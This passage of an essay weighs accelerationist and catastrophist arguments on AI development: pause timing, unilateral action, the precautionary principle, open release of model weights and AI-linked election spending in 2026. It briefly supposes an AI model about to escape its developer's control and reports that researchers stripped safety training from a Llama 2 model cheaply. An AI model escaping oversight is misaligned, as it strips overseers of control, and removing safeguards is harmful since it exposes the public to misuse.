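Because nobody knows which row or column of the table is right, two people who accept the same model and values could disagree about whether to launch today or wait nine years. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence and then be prepared to pause before using it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that point, because researchers could study the actual system.

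In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper and in a recent one by Amodei "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's advice does depend on developers being able to stop just before the most profitable step, when their rivals may be only months behind.

Waiting can also be dangerous because of the AI that already exists. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the risk of taking a further step in development from the risk of remaining at the current level. A pause stops only the first. In the paper's simplest case, a month's delay is worthwhile if what the developer learns reduces the risk of later development by more than the month of waiting adds. For example, if a month of research would reduce the risk of the remaining development from 10% to 9.8%, the pause is worthwhile as long as existing systems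 add less than 0.2 percentage points of risk that month. This is a sensible way to organise the disagreement, but each camp would still use its own estimates of these risks.

### Two licences from one rule

To justify acting alone, an argument from urgency needs a further rule that if enough lives depend on an act, a person may do it without the agreement of the others it affects. Neither Andreessen nor Yudkowsky and Soares state the rule this bluntly. But a developer who argues that "delay kills" needs something like it to justify releasing a dangerous model without permission, as does an activist who argues that "AI will kill us" to justify shutting down a laboratory that the law allows to operate.

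Suppose the rule applies whenever a person expects an act to save at least 10 million lives. A developer wants to release a model now, and an activist wants to delay it by a year. There are 8 billion people alive, so both count each percentage point of extinction risk as 80 million expected deaths.

| Estimate | Developer | Activist |
|---|---|---|
| Lives lost if the release is a year later | 30 million | 5 million |
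| Extra chance of extinction if the release is now | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Expected deaths from that extra chance | 8 million | 80 million |
| Net lives saved by the preferred act | 22 million, by releasing now | 75 million, by delaying |

The rule permits the developer to release the model and the activist to sabotage the release. It then permits the developer to get around the sabotage, perhaps by launching in secret, and the activist to break in earlier next time. Both are sincere and have followed the rule correctly. The rule cannot settle which of them may act, because it permits anyone with a large enough estimate to act.

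Letting the person with the larger estimate prevail would reward exaggeration, and estimates can grow almost without limit. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) quotes a calculation by Bostrom that assumes a 1% chance of 10^54 future people. On those figures, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion lives today, so this reasoning could justify almost anything.

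Letting the person with the better evidence prevail is more reasonable, but somebody has to decide whose evidence is better. If the developer and the activist each decide that for themselves, they still have no way to settle their dispute. This is Kant's objection to judging one's own case, and having more lives at stake makes it more important to have a judge whom both sides must obey.

Urgency still matters to the test of last resort. If a model were about to escape its developer's control and an engineer could cut the power, few people would want her to convene an assembly first. Her act would be brief and quickly reversible. The same is true of a doctor who gives a dying patient an unapproved drug with the patient's consent. These emergencies justify a particular act, but they don't give the engineer control over AI policy or the doctor control over drug approval.

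### Reasons to treat the two camps differently

Catastrophists often say that their fears deserve priority because extinction is irreversible, while a society that waits can proceed later. Accelerationists can reply that the deaths of patients during the wait are irreversible too. That is true, but temporary restraint still has an advantage because a society that delays too long has people left to notice the mistake and correct it.

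The test of reversibility favours catastrophists when they ask for a pause with an end date. It gives weaker support to a permanent ban, which may be hard to lift. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become a lasting one, especially under a strict global regime that leaves nowhere to continue the work. The test counts against irreversible methods of slowing AI down, such as killing a researcher.

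Accelerationists can claim special treatment because they don't force anyone to do anything, whereas a ban needs inspectors, fines and ultimately police. Andreessen describes markets as willing buyers meeting willing sellers. That description fits the sale of a calculator, but an AI company's customers cannot accept its risks on behalf of everyone else.

Enforcement has serious dangers of its own. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to protect their own authority, and warn that human extinction is the perfect excuse for it. They cite American nuclear policy, which gave the president alone the power to launch an attack. A catastrophist who proposes worldwide surveillance of computing should have to show who would control the surveillance and how people could end it.

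A company can slow down without coercing anyone by using some of its lead over competitors to test its models for longer. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. The company decides alone, but only about its own product, so it needs much less authority than a company that releases a dangerous model or an activist who closes a rival's office.

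Profit seems to separate the camps more clearly. Investors in AI companies make money from faster development, while Kaufmyn was sentenced to jail for protesting. Andreessen answers the suspicion of self-interest by citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of new technology keep only about 2% of its value. But 2% of $10 trillion is $200 billion, which is still a strong motive. The finding also covers only how the benefits of innovation are divided, not what happens when a technology causes a catastrophe.

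A financial interest justifies checking someone's claims more carefully, but it doesn't justify assuming they are false. Catastrophists can have financial interests too. A campaign group may raise more money when people are frightened, and an AI company that promotes safety may benefit from rules its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Accelerationists and catastrophists should therefore meet the same disclosure requirements.

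### The burden of proof

People who accept that all these reasons apply in both directions may still disagree about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. The precautionary principle favours protection. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty about threats of serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Stronger versions require those who introduce a technology to prove that it is safe.

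Andreessen calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and claims that its inventors wanted to prevent civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to German clean-air policy in the 1970s. His objection that it would have prevented nearly all progress applies only to the strong versions. By itself, the Rio version only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing.

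The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It values the freedom to innovate highly and places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. He also wants decision-makers to count the opportunities a restriction would destroy and keep restrictions in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. These are good requirements for any regulator. This burden of proof is harder to accept for risks of extinction, because conclusive evidence would come only when it was too late to act.

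In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle, which forbids creating risks without proof of safety, rules out every option. Delaying a drug protects some patients from its side effects but exposes others to the disease, so the principle forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. People think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

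Sunstein's objection to strict precaution also applies to AI. A strict precautionary rule would forbid releasing a powerful model because it might cause a disaster. It would also forbid a pause, because a pause might move development to less careful countries or leave diseases uncured. Bostrom adds that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance more suddenly when the pause ends. Sunstein still defends a narrower principle that gives special attention to the worst outcomes when nobody can assign probabilities to them, provided that people also consider the downsides of the precautions.

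More's principle has a similar problem when both options are new, because it makes the burden of proof depend on who is innovating. If one company wants to release a model and another wants to release software that disables it, both are innovating and both would restrict what other people can do, so it is unclear which company bears the burden.

It makes more sense to place the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something irreversible to people who have not agreed to it. That is often the builder, but it would also include an activist who plans to destroy a laboratory's only copy of its research, or a government that wants a ban with no procedure for ending it. A developer who wants to run a small, contained experiment would have less to prove. Anyone who favours this rule has to accept openly that, if the developer in the example above is right, waiting a year for proof will lead to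 30 million preventable deaths.

It also matters who decides when the proof is good enough. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000 on physics experiments, objects that the acceptable risk of catastrophe depended on the personal criteria of whichever scientists an experiment's managers chose to consult. Those criteria might be sincere and thoughtful but still differ from most people's. The same objection applies to AI companies that choose their own thresholds for dangerous models.

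### Releasing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can withdraw the model or block users who misuse it. Once the company publishes the weights, people make copies, and no one can recall them all. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported removing the safety training from one of Meta's openly released Llama 2 models for less than $200.

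Accelerationists have good arguments for open release. Independent researchers can study the model, small companies can adapt it, and no single firm or government can cut off everyone's access. The last is a democratic argument, since a few companies that kept all the best models to themselves would have great power over everybody else. Open release also does well on publicity, because outsiders can check what the model does.

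Openly releasing a model's weights does badly on reversibility and on openness to challenge. If a court or legislature decides a month later that the release was a mistake, it can fine the company but cannot retrieve the weights. The release also affects people outside the company's country. In 2024, the US Commerce Department recommended monitoring open models without restricting those then available. That gave American developers some official support, but only for the models the department had considered and only within the United States.

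A developer may argue that similar models are already public, so one more release adds little danger. This argument is strong if the new model is no more capable than those models. It weakens with each small improvement, because every developer can point to the last release, much as the people who published the hydrogen bomb's design in 1979 could point to earlier disclosures. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since several companies could publish such a model.

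Withholding the weights is also a unilateral decision, and it may deprive people of something valuable, but the company can still publish them next year. In the meantime, it could let independent researchers study the model and offer public access through its own servers, which would provide many of the benefits of open release and reveal some of the dangers. A company that skipped these steps could not call open release a last resort.

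The legitimacy of acting alone should not depend on the motive. Suppose a catastrophist employee leaks a dangerous model's weights to prove the danger and get the technology stopped. His leak is as irreversible as an accelerationist's release, and it is harder to justify than a warning that keeps the weights private.

### Rival money in the 2026 elections

Both camps also tried to influence the legislators who might settle these questions. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network supports a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the network raised more than $125 million in 2025. Its donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz,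 OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna.

On the other side, Public First Action and its allied super PACs support stricter rules. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026, less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised the year before. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's total political giving for the election cycle at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million, most of it for Republicans and not all of it related to AI.

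| Candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Melissa Bean, Democrat, Illinois | Over $1 million from Leading the Future | Won her primary |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million from a Public First PAC | Won her primary |
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | Leading the Future pledged millions against him | Lost his primary |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Over $300,000 from Leading the Future, in the primaries | Won in November |
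| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina | Over $500,000 from Leading the Future's network | Lost in November |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | Over $500,000 from Leading the Future's network | Lost in November |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina | At least $2 million from Leading the Future's network | Lost in November |

Miller and colleagues give a higher figure for Graham's Senate race, $4.8 million from a new group closely linked to Leading the Future. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* relays WIRED's finding that most of the network's competitive candidates lost, although the network had put most of its money into candidates who already expected to win. Brockman also backed out of giving a further $25 million in September.

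These results don't show how much the money mattered. Democrats did well across the country, so Graham might have lost whatever anyone spent, and Foushee and Bean might have won their primaries anyway. The threat of spending may also affect people who don't appear in a table of results. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project accused Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers to keep them from taking political risks to support AI safety.

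By the same six tests, political spending is easier to defend than open release or sabotage. Voters can reject a candidate no matter how much a donor spends, opponents can answer the advertisements, and another election follows in two years. American law permits it, but, like lobbying, the money influences the institution that is supposed to authorise or restrain the donors, which makes that institution's approval less independent.

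Both sides have transparency problems. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but voters may learn little if an advertisement paid for by AI investors discusses immigration or crime. Public First Action, a nonprofit, does not have to name its donors. Anthropic disclosed its own gift, but voters cannot tell who else gave.

Anyone who thinks it wrong for Andreessen to spend millions against a legislator who wants stricter rules should also object if Anthropic spends millions against one who wants looser rules. Anthropic's supporters might say that its money is different because it defends the public's power to make rules. That aim counts in its favour, and a legislature that keeps its power to regulate can still decide to let companies proceed. But both companies' leaders would profit from laws that suit them, and voters didn't choose them to speak for the public. A limit on donations, or a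 requirement to name the donors in every advertisement, would apply to both companies.

### Who defines the catastrophe

The donors also influence which dangers politicians take seriously. Cremer and Kemp made a related complaint about academic research on existential risk, which includes human extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's future. In a paper first circulated in 2021, they argued that a small, unrepresentative group had defined the subject. Its most influential members combined three uncommon beliefs: that technology should transform human nature, that more happy lives are always better, and that the far future should often come first.

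The group's best-known definition of existential risk included extinction, but also a future in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology, because humanity would have failed to reach its potential. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They also point out that billionaires funded much of the field and that its members were advising governments and the United Nations, so the dispute mattered outside academia.

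Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that being unrepresentative does not make a person wrong. Astronomers who study asteroids, for example, are also unrepresentative. If a majority had to approve each research grant, AI risks might have gone unstudied until most people had heard of them. The criticism has more force when the same group moves from estimating a danger to deciding what everyone should give up to avoid it. Other people are entitled to a say in how much medical progress to sacrifice for safety, because that is a choice and not an estimate that can be right or wrong, like the chance of extinction.

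The criticism applies at least as well to accelerationist investors. Cremer and Kemp borrow a definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that random selection from the population would be unlikely to produce. A few venture capitalists in California easily fit that definition. They also have their own definition of catastrophe. Andreessen writes that a society without growth ends in collapse and death, and he lists sustainability and risk management among the names of a "demoralization campaign". Most people probably want both economic growth and some risk management.

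Andreessen attacks experts who are "unelected, and unaccountable" and who play God with other people's lives. His complaint is close to Cremer and Kemp's, and it applies equally to him. He might answer that investors lose money when they are wrong, whereas professors keep their jobs. Investors do lose money when their products fail to sell, but markets do much less to penalize them for a product that sells well and endangers people who never bought it.

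Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking, and they expect a diverse group to make better judgements than a few experts. This is uncertain for a subject as technical as AI, where an assembly would depend on its witnesses. Its members might never meet a patient waiting for a new treatment if Yudkowsky chose the witnesses, or hear why an engineer had resigned if Andreessen did.
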